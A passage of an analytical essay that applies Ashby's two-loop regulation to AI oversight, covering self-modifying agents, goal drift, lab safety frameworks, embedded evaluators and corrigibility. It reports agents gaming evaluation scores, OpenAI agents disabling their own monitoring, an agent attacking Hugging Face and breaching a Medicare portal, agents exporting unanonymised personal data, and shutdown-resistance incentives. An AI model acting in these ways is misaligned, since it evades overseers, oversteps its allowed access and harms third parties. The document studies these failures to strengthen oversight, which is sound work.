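*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this to oversight. It argues that an agent has to learn from safety training and runtime guardrails, so they are incomplete protection if the agent controls how it learns. The direction of the argument is sound, but the formula gives a worst case. Large neural networks often learn from far fewer examples than such bounds require, so an agent can lose the guarantee and still be able to learn. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents also did not change their language models' weights, which limits how much of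 that ability they could have lost.

### Can the fast loop alter the slow loop?

In the main experiments with both systems, the agents could rewrite much of the fast loop, and hyperagents could rewrite the procedure that proposed changes, but neither could edit the scoring and selection code. Zhang and colleagues also ran the hyperagents in isolated containers without general access to outside networks, and withheld the final test tasks from them.

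This kind of separation was enough for the homeostat, because the magnets carried no information about the relays. The newer agents can model the slow loop. A hyperagent's meta agent receives the results of earlier evaluations and the number of rounds remaining. Some hyperagents wrote themselves a tool for tracking scores across generations and a memory for storing conclusions about them. In one stored note, a hyperagent recorded that an earlier version had reviewed papers too harshly and that a later one had over-corrected, accepting 94 per cent of them.

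The hyperagents used this information to improve at their tasks, as the researchers had hoped, but an agent could also use it to produce whatever readings keep the slow loop inactive. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the final test does not stop agents from gaming the scores used during the search.

The theory of self-modification suggests that a realistic agent has a reason to do this if a bad reading would lead to a change in its goals, the case that most concerned Hubinger and colleagues. An agent that plans as if its goals will never change has no such reason. The hyperagents, however, improved partly by tracking how earlier versions had scored and planning their next edits around the results.

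## Language-model agents with bounded goals

Many AI agents never edit their own code, but they all add to their own context, the text of instructions, actions and results that the language model reads before each step. After several hundred steps, the context may contain one paragraph of instructions and a hundred pages of the agent's own work. By then the agent may be pursuing a different goal from the one its user gave it, which researchers call goal drift.

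*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, May 2026), a position paper, proposes controlling goal drift with Ashby's two loops. Its programme, called Agent Cybernetics, changes what Ashby's slow loop is allowed to do.

### The Agent Cybernetics proposal

Wang and colleagues derive six design principles from classical cybernetics, and the third applies Ashby's ultrastability to goals. The essential variables are the agent's task objectives, and their limits define a region around the goal where the agent should stay.

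Their most detailed example is a coding agent. Every 20 to 50 steps, the program that runs the language model (its harness) inserts a record into the context with four parts:

- the original specification
- the requirements completed so far
- the requirements still to do
- the requirements that the current code breaks.

This is the fast loop, which also includes monitors that make the agent replan when it approaches the edge of the region. When the list of broken requirements has not shrunk over several checkpoints in a row, the slow loop reformulates the goal, divides it into new sub-goals or calls a human. Wang and colleagues leave the number of checkpoints open. With a checkpoint every 30 steps and a threshold of four, a requirement would have to stay broken for at least 90 steps before the slow loop acted.

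The paper contains no experiments, and Wang and colleagues write that existing systems largely lack the slow loop. Other researchers have tested parts of the fast loop.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, had language models play customers in simulated shopping and airline conversations. At each turn they measured the divergence D between the model's predictions for the next words and those of GPT-4.1, which had the same goal and history. They then fitted the change from one turn to the next with a straight line,

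ΔD = a + bD.

If b is negative, a large divergence D tends to shrink, and D settles around −a/b. D did settle, and restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the level at which it settled. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6.

Restating the goal therefore helps, but a fall of 14 per cent is modest, and drift resumed in some models after the reminders. Where drift does settle, its level may still be outside the limits. The conversations were also short and the models fairly small.

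The reminder also has to stay in the context. Long-running agents summarise earlier text to save space, and *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found that the summaries dropped standing rules that agents had reliably obeyed while the rules were visible. The effect was 8.3 times larger for an organisation's own policies than for hard safety norms. Keeping the rules in a protected part of the context, which took about 47 tokens, brought violations back to zero in the main tests, though Chen also reports cases where this fails.

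This finding points to a problem with the sixth principle of Agent Cybernetics, which is to keep a passage only if it makes the agent more likely to take the right next step. A rule that matters once in a thousand steps would usually fail that test, so the harness should store the specification and the rules where the agent's summaries cannot affect them.

A fixed interval may not be the best timing for reminders either. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) used a second agent to watch the first and intervene when it seemed to be straying from its goal. On seven question-answering benchmarks, an untrained supervisor raised performance by 1.84 points. A supervisor trained on the results of its interventions raised it by 6.66 points, while intervening less than once per task on average. In a team of agents with five roles, the untrained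 supervisor made results worse, while the trained one improved them by 5.34 points. These scores measure correct answers rather than safety, but the supervisor improved them without revising the goal.

### When the slow loop can redraw the limits

Wang and colleagues credit Ashby with a slow loop that restructures the region itself when violations persist. His slow loop changed the kitten's reactions to fire but left the temperature limit alone. In the notation used for the kitten, with an essential variable e, limits a and b, and parameters p, the two designs respond to trouble as follows:

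- Ashby: e stays outside [a, b], so p changes to p′.
- Agent Cybernetics: e stays outside [a, b] despite the fast loop's corrections, so [a, b] may change to [a′, b′].

Suppose an agent has to make a program respond within 200 milliseconds. Under Ashby's scheme, it would keep trying other ways of writing the program, whereas under Agent Cybernetics it might eventually raise the limit to 300. The fast loop of Agent Cybernetics already does part of what Ashby's slow loop does, because it makes the agent replan when it gets close to the limit. The loop that revises the goal adds a further level, and Ashby left that revision to natural selection or the builder.

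There is a good case for this level, because users change their minds and their first specifications are often wrong. Sometimes no behaviour can meet a specification. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) creates such cases by altering the tests in established coding benchmarks. If the specification implies that a function should return 4, the altered test may require 5. An agent can pass only by violating the specification, and Ashby's slow loop would search endlessly for an acceptable setting. The agent would be more useful if it reported the contradiction so that somebody could correct it.

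The danger is that persistent failure looks much the same whether a goal is impossible or merely difficult. Let q be the share of tasks with a faulty specification, and suppose these always trigger the slow loop. Let f be the chance that a task with a sound specification triggers it too, because the agent is struggling. The share of triggers that come from faulty specifications is then

q / (q + (1 − q)f).

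With q = 0.05 and f = 0.2, this is about 21 per cent. Nearly four in five triggers would come from goals that needed more work or a better agent, and lowering the standard in those cases would be a mistake.

Lowering the standard stops the alarm as effectively as meeting it. Small revisions can also add up. If each one raised the current limit by 10%, eight would take it from 200 milliseconds to more than 400. AI laboratories face a similar temptation to loosen their own safety thresholds when they revise them.

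Wang and colleagues recognise part of this danger. They distinguish between a research agent's reformulating its question because of evidence and its doing so merely to match what it has started doing, and they require a justification and explicit confirmation before the agent adopts a new question. But an agent that has drifted may struggle to make that distinction because, as they point out, the diluted goal has by then become normal in its context.

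### Human approval of revisions

A compromise would let the agent propose a new limit but allow only a person to adopt it. Agent Cybernetics does not require this, since it offers escalation to a human as an alternative to reformulating the goal. It does require a person's approval for destructive computer commands, such as deleting a database, however confident the agent is. It seems inconsistent to require approval for deleting a database but not for changing the goal that determines what to delete. If the rule also covered goals, the fast loop could not change the limits on its own.

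Approval is only as reliable as the reviewer's judgement, and the reviewer will often depend on the agent's own account of why it failed. With the figures above, about 21 of every 100 requests would be justified. If a careful reviewer approved all of these and rejected nine in ten of the others, about eight unjustified requests would still get through, so more than a quarter of the approved revisions would loosen a sound goal.

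The number of requests is also a problem. Wang and colleagues list as an open question how to escalate the right actions without making human oversight a bottleneck. One of their suggestions is to learn from operators' feedback when to ask. That could save time, but if a tired operator approved fifty requests in a row, the system would learn to stop asking, and the fast loop would indirectly regain control of the limits.

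A more workable rule would let the agent change its plan or tighten a limit without permission, but require a person's approval to loosen one. The agent would pause that part of the task while it waited. For safety limits, the agent could have no way to request a change during a task. Some useful work would go undone when a limit was wrong, but that is usually better than removing a limit that was right. Nobody knows how well reviewers would perform under such a rule, and Wang and colleagues offer no data on it.

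### Rewards with a target

An agent has less reason to press against its limits if its goal can be satisfied. An agent with a goal such as "maximise sales" has never done enough. A bounded goal has a target, and going past the target is as much a failure as falling short.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, showed how to build such goals into a reward. Their subject was animal motivation. Let H be the state of an animal's internal variables, such as temperature and glucose, and H* the ideal state. The drive D(H) measures the distance between them:

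D(H) = (Σ|hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m).

With m = n = 2, this is the ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁).

Suppose an animal is 6 units short of water and 8 units short of food. Its drive is √(36 + 64) = 10. A meal supplies 8 units of food and a drink supplies 6 units of water.

| Event | Water, relative to target | Food, relative to target | Drive | Reward |
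|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −6 | −8 | 10 | – |
| First meal | −6 | 0 | 6 | +4 |
| Then a second meal | −6 | +8 | 10 | −4 |
| Or a drink instead | 0 | 0 | 0 | +6 |

An agent that earned a point for every unit of food would get 8 points from each meal and would keep eating without ever drinking, but the homeostatic reward for the second meal is negative. The total homeostatic reward is also limited, because the intermediate terms cancel over a sequence of actions, leaving the starting drive minus the final drive. This animal can therefore never earn more than 10 from its present state.

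Because of this cancellation, an animal that wandered 10 units from its target and came back would lose 10 and then gain 10, so the detour would not reduce its total reward, even if it was dangerous. Keramati and Gutkin solve this by discounting later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the total reward for the detour is −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1. They prove that with any discount factor below 1, the behaviour that earns the most discounted reward also minimises the discounted sum of deviations from the target.

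This scheme does not change the targets, just as Ashby's did not change the limits. With targets, unlike with a pair of limits, every deviation counts, including small ones that no overseer would mind.

A bounded goal can easily become unbounded if the agent also receives some other reward. Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a bonus T for tasty food, whatever the animal's state. Suppose there is one variable and the drive is its distance from the target. Each unit beyond the target then subtracts 1 from the reward, so with T = 2 the animal gains 1 from every extra unit and never has a reason to stop. If the drive is the square of the distance, the first extra unit subtracts 1 and the second subtracts 3, so the animal stops one unit above the target. Keramati and Gutkin chose exponents that make the penalty grow in this way, and their simulated animal settled above its target instead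 of eating without end.

AI designers would often be adding exactly this kind of bonus, because they want the agent to do useful work as well as stay within bounds. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes giving agents internal variables with preferred ranges, such as energy, heat and uncertainty, and using a weight λ to set how much these count against the task. If λ is too small, the task can override the ranges. The proposed variables also describe the agent's own condition, not the safety of other people. (Whether a target can ever be the agent's own belongs to the dispute over norms. The overseer's concern is who can change it.)

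### Balanced goals in language models

Developers usually give language-model agents their goals in words, so it matters whether telling a model about a target is enough. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this with four simple text simulations, two of them about homeostasis. They ran each simulation ten times for 100 steps with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

Both models mostly succeeded at the simplest test, which was to keep one number near a target. At each step the model chose how much to add, and a random change then pushed the number up or down. The model earned a point for each unit it added, but if the number ended more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for every unit of the gap.

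The agents often failed when they had two independent numbers to regulate. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both near their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, then began adding to the second at almost every step, and that number finished 227 above its target. In another run, the amounts it added kept growing. At step 97 it added 315 to a number that was already about 10,000 too high, which earned it 315 points and lost it more than 103,000.

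A third test let two totals grow without limit, but with diminishing returns, and rewarded keeping them balanced. The model had ten units to divide between them at each step. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku soon gave all ten to the first total and continued until the totals stood at 1,076 and 154. Under the scoring formula, its last ten units earned about 0.9 points but would have earned about 6.3 if added to the other total. An explicit hint about balance improved performance but did not prevent such failures.

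The models' behaviour lost points, so they were not exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been imitating their own recent actions or falling back on a habit of maximising, but the tests do not show which. The paper also does not establish how common the failures were, since it illustrates them with selected runs and gives no overall rates. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026. Neither learned from these rewards through training, so the results are evidence against relying on a description of the goal, not against Keramati and Gutkin's method.

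One line of ordinary code could keep both numbers near their targets by adding any shortfall and otherwise adding nothing. When a limit is this easy to state, enforcing it in the harness would be safer than relying on the model's memory.

### Goal drift under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how well agents keep a goal when their surroundings favour another. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. Over 30 quarters, it received news stories and emails that favoured the other aim but never ordered a change. The drift score measured how far this pressure reduced the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent, for example, gave a score of 0.2.

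When the prompt simply stated the goal, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. A stronger prompt, which told the profit-seeking agent that profit was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions completely, nearly eliminated the drift. This is an uncomfortable result for bounded goals, because the instruction that reduced the drift also removed any reason to balance one aim against another.

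Drift was harder to prevent when the agent first pursued a temporary goal and then had to return to its main one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps on the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell old ones.

When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless text of the same length, most drift scores fell sharply, so the length of the context did not seem to be the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant.

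In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test on newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and had each newer model take over from its transcript. Several of the newer models continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across all the trading tests. Some models recognised the right goal and invested new money correctly, but kept the unsuitable shares they had inherited.

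These results suggest that if an overseer responded to drift by handing the task to a better model but left the transcript in place, this slow loop would change the wrong parameter. A short test of obedience would also be an unreliable sensor. When Menon and colleagues gave the models directly conflicting instructions, Qwen3-235B followed the higher-ranking instruction more often than several models that had resisted drift better.

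The values that a model acquires in training also affect which limits it keeps. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule to follow through 12 randomly ordered tasks, while comments in the code argued against it. They repeated each experiment ten times. When the rule favoured speed over repeated security checks, GPT-5 mini was breaking it in every run by the ninth task. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, the model showed little drift. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy, exporting personal records without anonymising them after comments argued that the data would be more useful that way.

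The agent was keeping a different limit from the one the overseer had set, though some of this drift may look welcome because many people would prefer the extra security checks. The comments also resembled the evidence that would be grounds for revising a goal under Agent Cybernetics. One contained a claim that outside auditors had found a critical privacy violation. An agent authorized to reformulate its goal could cite such a comment as justification, whether or not the audit had taken place.

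Resistance to drift is a problem if it makes an agent slow to accept a legitimate correction. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in its main instructions to low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned before acting. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. A person could therefore approve a corrected goal and see it in the agent's instructions while the agent kept working towards the old one.

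## Safety thresholds and outside evaluators at AI laboratories

When an agent keeps pursuing an old goal after a correction, its developer can still retrain, restrict or withdraw it. The largest AI laboratories have published frameworks that set out when they will take such steps. By analogy with Ashby's scheme, each framework is a slow loop run by people. The fast loop is the training and use of the models, and evaluations are the sensors. The limits are thresholds for what a model can do or how it behaves. When a model crosses a threshold, the laboratory is supposed to respond with more training, tighter restrictions or a halt.

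Nobody gained anything when the relay in Ashby's homeostat stayed open, but a laboratory's managers gain a good deal when a model stays below a safety threshold, because they also have to get models finished and sold.

### Who can move the thresholds

OpenAI assessed its 2026 models under its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (April 2025), which covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so it needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model could open new routes, so it needs safeguards during development. OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework, and OpenAI's leadership decides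 on them, overseen by a board committee.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described this version as focusing more sharply on the most important risks and setting stronger requirements for reducing them. The revision also loosened some rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and instead addressed it through its terms of service. About a year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* included risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control.

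The exception for rivals makes each laboratory's limit depend on the others' limits. Suppose five laboratories have limits of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a danger scale, and all of them have this exception. Once the fifth releases a model at 45, the other four may release models at that level too. OpenAI's exception has conditions, including that its own release must not meaningfully add to the overall risk, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them.

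Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer could propose changes to the policy, and the board approved them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In version 3.0, published in February, Anthropic (2026) separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its own duties now centre on a safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports, some of which receive outside review. By July the company had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

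*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Both the conclusion and the concerns seem right. A limit nobody intends to enforce gives false reassurance, but replacing it with a report removes the automatic link between sensor and response that made Ashby's slow loop work.

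Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it applies safeguards before a model reaches these levels and uses early-warning evaluations to detect when a model is approaching them. This meets Ashby's condition that critical states should lie inside the fatal limits. The April 2026 revision added a section on governance and, in some domains, "Tracked Capability Levels". An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the revision an improvement overall but called the governance section thin because the framework still depends on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

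All three companies can therefore move their own thresholds, which is common practice. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that twelve companies have rules for updating their policies but only eight set conditions for halting development.

Laboratories have good reason to revise their thresholds, since the first ones described systems that nobody had yet built, but revision makes it harder to tell whether a model has crossed one. The writer Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 report replaced simple threshold definitions with more detailed ones. He also found it odd that the report left cyberattacks out of its core threats, when OpenAI treats cybersecurity as one of its main categories.

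Capability thresholds also differ from Ashby's limits because laboratories rarely reverse a crossing. The homeostat's slow loop brought the magnet back inside its limits, whereas a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability usually leaves it in place and adds safeguards around the model. Safety then depends on those safeguards, since the capability stays above the threshold. Thresholds for conduct, such as the results of alignment tests, are closer to Ashby's limits because more training can bring a bad result back within bounds.

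### How the slow loop performed in 2026

The clearest case of a conduct threshold stopping a release came in September, when OpenAI shelved its planned GPT-6.1 Astra model after it fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The tests served as a sensor, and the company gave up a product in response to a bad reading. Shelving an unreleased model does little harm, so a laboratory has a fairly safe fallback before release, though not a verified one like those in aircraft.

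OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If developers have learned from an earlier failure how to satisfy the tests, a later pass is weaker evidence of good behaviour than a first-attempt pass. Suppose half of all candidate models behave well and always pass, and 10 per cent of the others also pass. A model that passes has a 91 per cent chance of being well behaved. If training against the tests raises the pass rate of the badly behaved models to 50 per cent, that chance falls to 67 per cent. Using new tests that the developers have not trained against would avoid this loss.

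OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The company had determined on 7 August that its Astra models might reach the Critical capability threshold for cybersecurity, and its autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

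These steps held up many workloads, which shows that a company will sometimes slow its own fast loop. They were not a complete halt, because Astra work that met the new security rules continued. Whether this satisfied the 2025 framework depends on whether those rules count as safeguards of a Critical standard, and OpenAI made that judgement itself. An attack on another company also revealed part of what the sensor should have detected. OpenAI had not been monitoring every training run in which models used tools, and it extended the monitoring afterwards.

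OpenAI's new monitoring is the closest thing in these frameworks to Ashby's relay. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects a concern. If the concern is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

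Pausing when in doubt is a good default, but the hour's delay before the pause is a weakness. An agent that acts every five seconds could take 720 actions in that time. The delay may be acceptable in a sealed environment, but it would be far too long for an agent already attacking someone else's computers. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, so there will be steady pressure to do less of it.

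Information can also take months to reach people outside the laboratory. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A government can act as a slow loop around the company, with powers the company lacks, but this one could not respond for three months because it did not know about the breach.

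A more basic failure occurs when the fast loop interferes with the sensor. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that some of OpenAI's agents had weakened the safety monitoring that applied to them.

Anthropic's monitoring had less obvious problems. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier's coverage, which it had not noticed at the time. Its best task-based tests of automated research had also saturated, meaning that models now score too near the top for the tests to measure further progress.

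When a test saturates, people have to estimate what it can no longer measure, and they may disagree. Anthropic concluded in February that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. After the August report, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two organisations had access to much of the same evidence but could not settle whether the models had crossed it.

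Reading a model's written reasoning is another way to see what it is doing, but the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In the past, outside evaluators mainly tested finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is too late because a model may do harm inside the company long before the public can use it, for instance by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by testing the model alone. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, points out that the Hugging Face incident arose well before the final stage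 of development, so a test of the finished model could not have prevented it.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would put the limit at the start of training instead of at release. OpenAI calls full safety cases, like those used in aviation, an aspiration.

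Embedded evaluators work inside the company during development. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have "employee-like access". A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms of individual pilots.

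| Arrangement | Access | Limits on independence |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six staff | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may request redactions, and what employees say needs its attestation or separate proof |
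| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only | OpenAI approves the staff and any extra access, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

The benefit of a second evaluator depends on how much its evidence differs from the laboratory's. If the laboratory's tests and the evaluator's tests each miss one dangerous model in five, and their errors are independent, together they miss one in 25. An evaluator who sees only the laboratory's test results will tend to repeat the laboratory's mistakes, and the combined figure will stay close to one in five. The right to run new tests therefore matters a great deal. Transluce can use some of its own tools. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR will be able to set its own priorities when it examines OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning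 run.

Outside evaluators can also gather independent evidence by talking to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of OpenAI's assessors seemed able to do so and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that other researchers contrasted the programme with the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

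The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction in the table, because some of the worst risks may arise before release. OpenAI has softened it by agreeing to give the board's Safety and Security Committee the complete findings. The committee can act on them, but nobody outside the company will know whether it should have acted.

Wider access for evaluators does not guarantee that the public can check their conclusions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That is a fair concern for a company that thinks faster progress is dangerous, and METR disclosed what kinds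 of evidence were missing. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence, much of which METR said was open to several interpretations.

Money can also compromise independence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, and Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

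Embedded evaluators improve monitoring, and they may embarrass a company into acting. None of the published terms gives them the power to stop a training run or set a threshold, so the company still controls the limits and the response. If an evaluator's adverse finding triggered a pause that lasted until the board gave public reasons for lifting it, the evaluator would add a second slow feedback loop.

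### When a system has reason to accept correction

Retraining and shutdown work only if the system lets people carry them out. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its developers' attempts to correct it. It should also not deceive them, and it should help maintain its safety mechanisms and preserve all these properties in its later versions and in any system it builds. The last requirement is especially hard to meet when an AI can modify itself.

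Most goals give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose an agent expects a payoff of 10 if it keeps running and 1 if somebody shuts it down. It gains 9 by blocking the switch. Its designers could remove this incentive by adding 9 to its payoff whenever they shut it down. If they added 12, it would gain 3 by provoking a shutdown. With exactly 9, it has no reason to interfere with the switch, but also no reason to preserve it. If deleting the switch's code made the program run slightly faster, the agent would delete it. Soares and colleagues found that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

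*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that pursues what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch. Let U be the action's value to the person, with shutdown worth 0. Acting at once is worth the average of U. If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0, so it is never worse than acting at once and is better whenever the action might be harmful.

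For example, suppose the action is worth 10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad. The last column of the table allows for a person who sometimes chooses wrongly, equally often for good and bad actions.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of letting a perfect judge decide | Error rate above which the robot prefers to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | 1 | 7 | 46 per cent |
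| 90 per cent | 7 | 9 | 18 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The robot has reason to accept correction because it is uncertain and trusts the person's judgement. Both its uncertainty and its trust are likely to shrink as a system becomes more capable than its overseers. Any loss from asking also weakens the robot's reason to accept correction. At 99 per cent confidence, the robot will act without permission if the delay reduces utility by more than 0.2, even if the person never makes a mistake.

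The robot's confidence also has to be justified. Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a programming error in the range of goals the system considers possible can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. If the error rules out the true goal, the robot may end up in the bottom row of the table and be completely wrong. People would then have good reason to press the switch, but the robot would treat their decision as a mistake. The game also leaves out the possibility that the robot influences the person's choice, which would be much like reward tampering.

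Language models do not calculate payoffs in this way, so developers cannot use the game to predict whether a particular model will resist. The game does show that a system's willingness to be corrected can depend on beliefs that learning will change. A developer who relied on that willingness would have to recheck it after each significant change, and should keep the means of shutdown where the system cannot reach them.

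### The argument that no control method can work

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI safety research, argued in *The Control Problem* (2023) that no control method can safely contain the effects of self-sufficient learning machinery. Such machinery keeps itself running, replaces its own parts and goes on learning without needing people.

The argument starts from the different needs of people and machines. People need air, water and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can operate, and their factories may work better, in conditions that would kill us. As the machinery changes, some variants will happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help them persist and spread, whether or not anybody intended it, much as in natural selection. To keep the surroundings habitable for people, a control system would have to detect the machinery's effects, predict their consequences and correct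 the harmful ones in time. Ellen argues that the effects are too many and too varied for any control system to track, including one built into the machinery, so some will escape correction and, over a long enough period, accumulate until people cannot survive.

This is a serious objection to Ashby's scheme as a permanent safeguard. It is strongest where the fast loop produces new variants faster than the slow loop can check them. Ashby's law of requisite variety seems to support the objection, since a regulator with too few responses cannot hold the outcome constant.

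But the law applies to particular regulators facing particular disturbances, so it does not show that every regulator has too few responses. A slow loop need not respond to effects that leave the essential variables alone, and a single response may deal with many different faults. Similarly, no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, yet programmers can prove that many individual programs do. Even if no method could control every learning machine, one might still control a particular machine in a particular environment.

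The word "eventually" also depends on an assumption about how the risk changes. If the chance of an uncorrected catastrophe stays at 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 1,000 years is about 37 per cent, and it approaches zero over longer periods. If the chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the chance of never having one is about 98 per cent. Ellen has reason to doubt that the risk would fall like this, because selection would keep producing new variants. But his conclusion requires the stronger claim that the risk could not fall fast enough in any system people might build. Whether that is true depends on how quickly the machinery changes, how much of the change is harmful and how well its overseers can correct it.

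Current AI systems are not self-sufficient by his definition, because they depend on power stations and chip factories that people still run. Overseers can therefore still control the systems by cutting off their supplies, which they could not do if the systems were self-sufficient.
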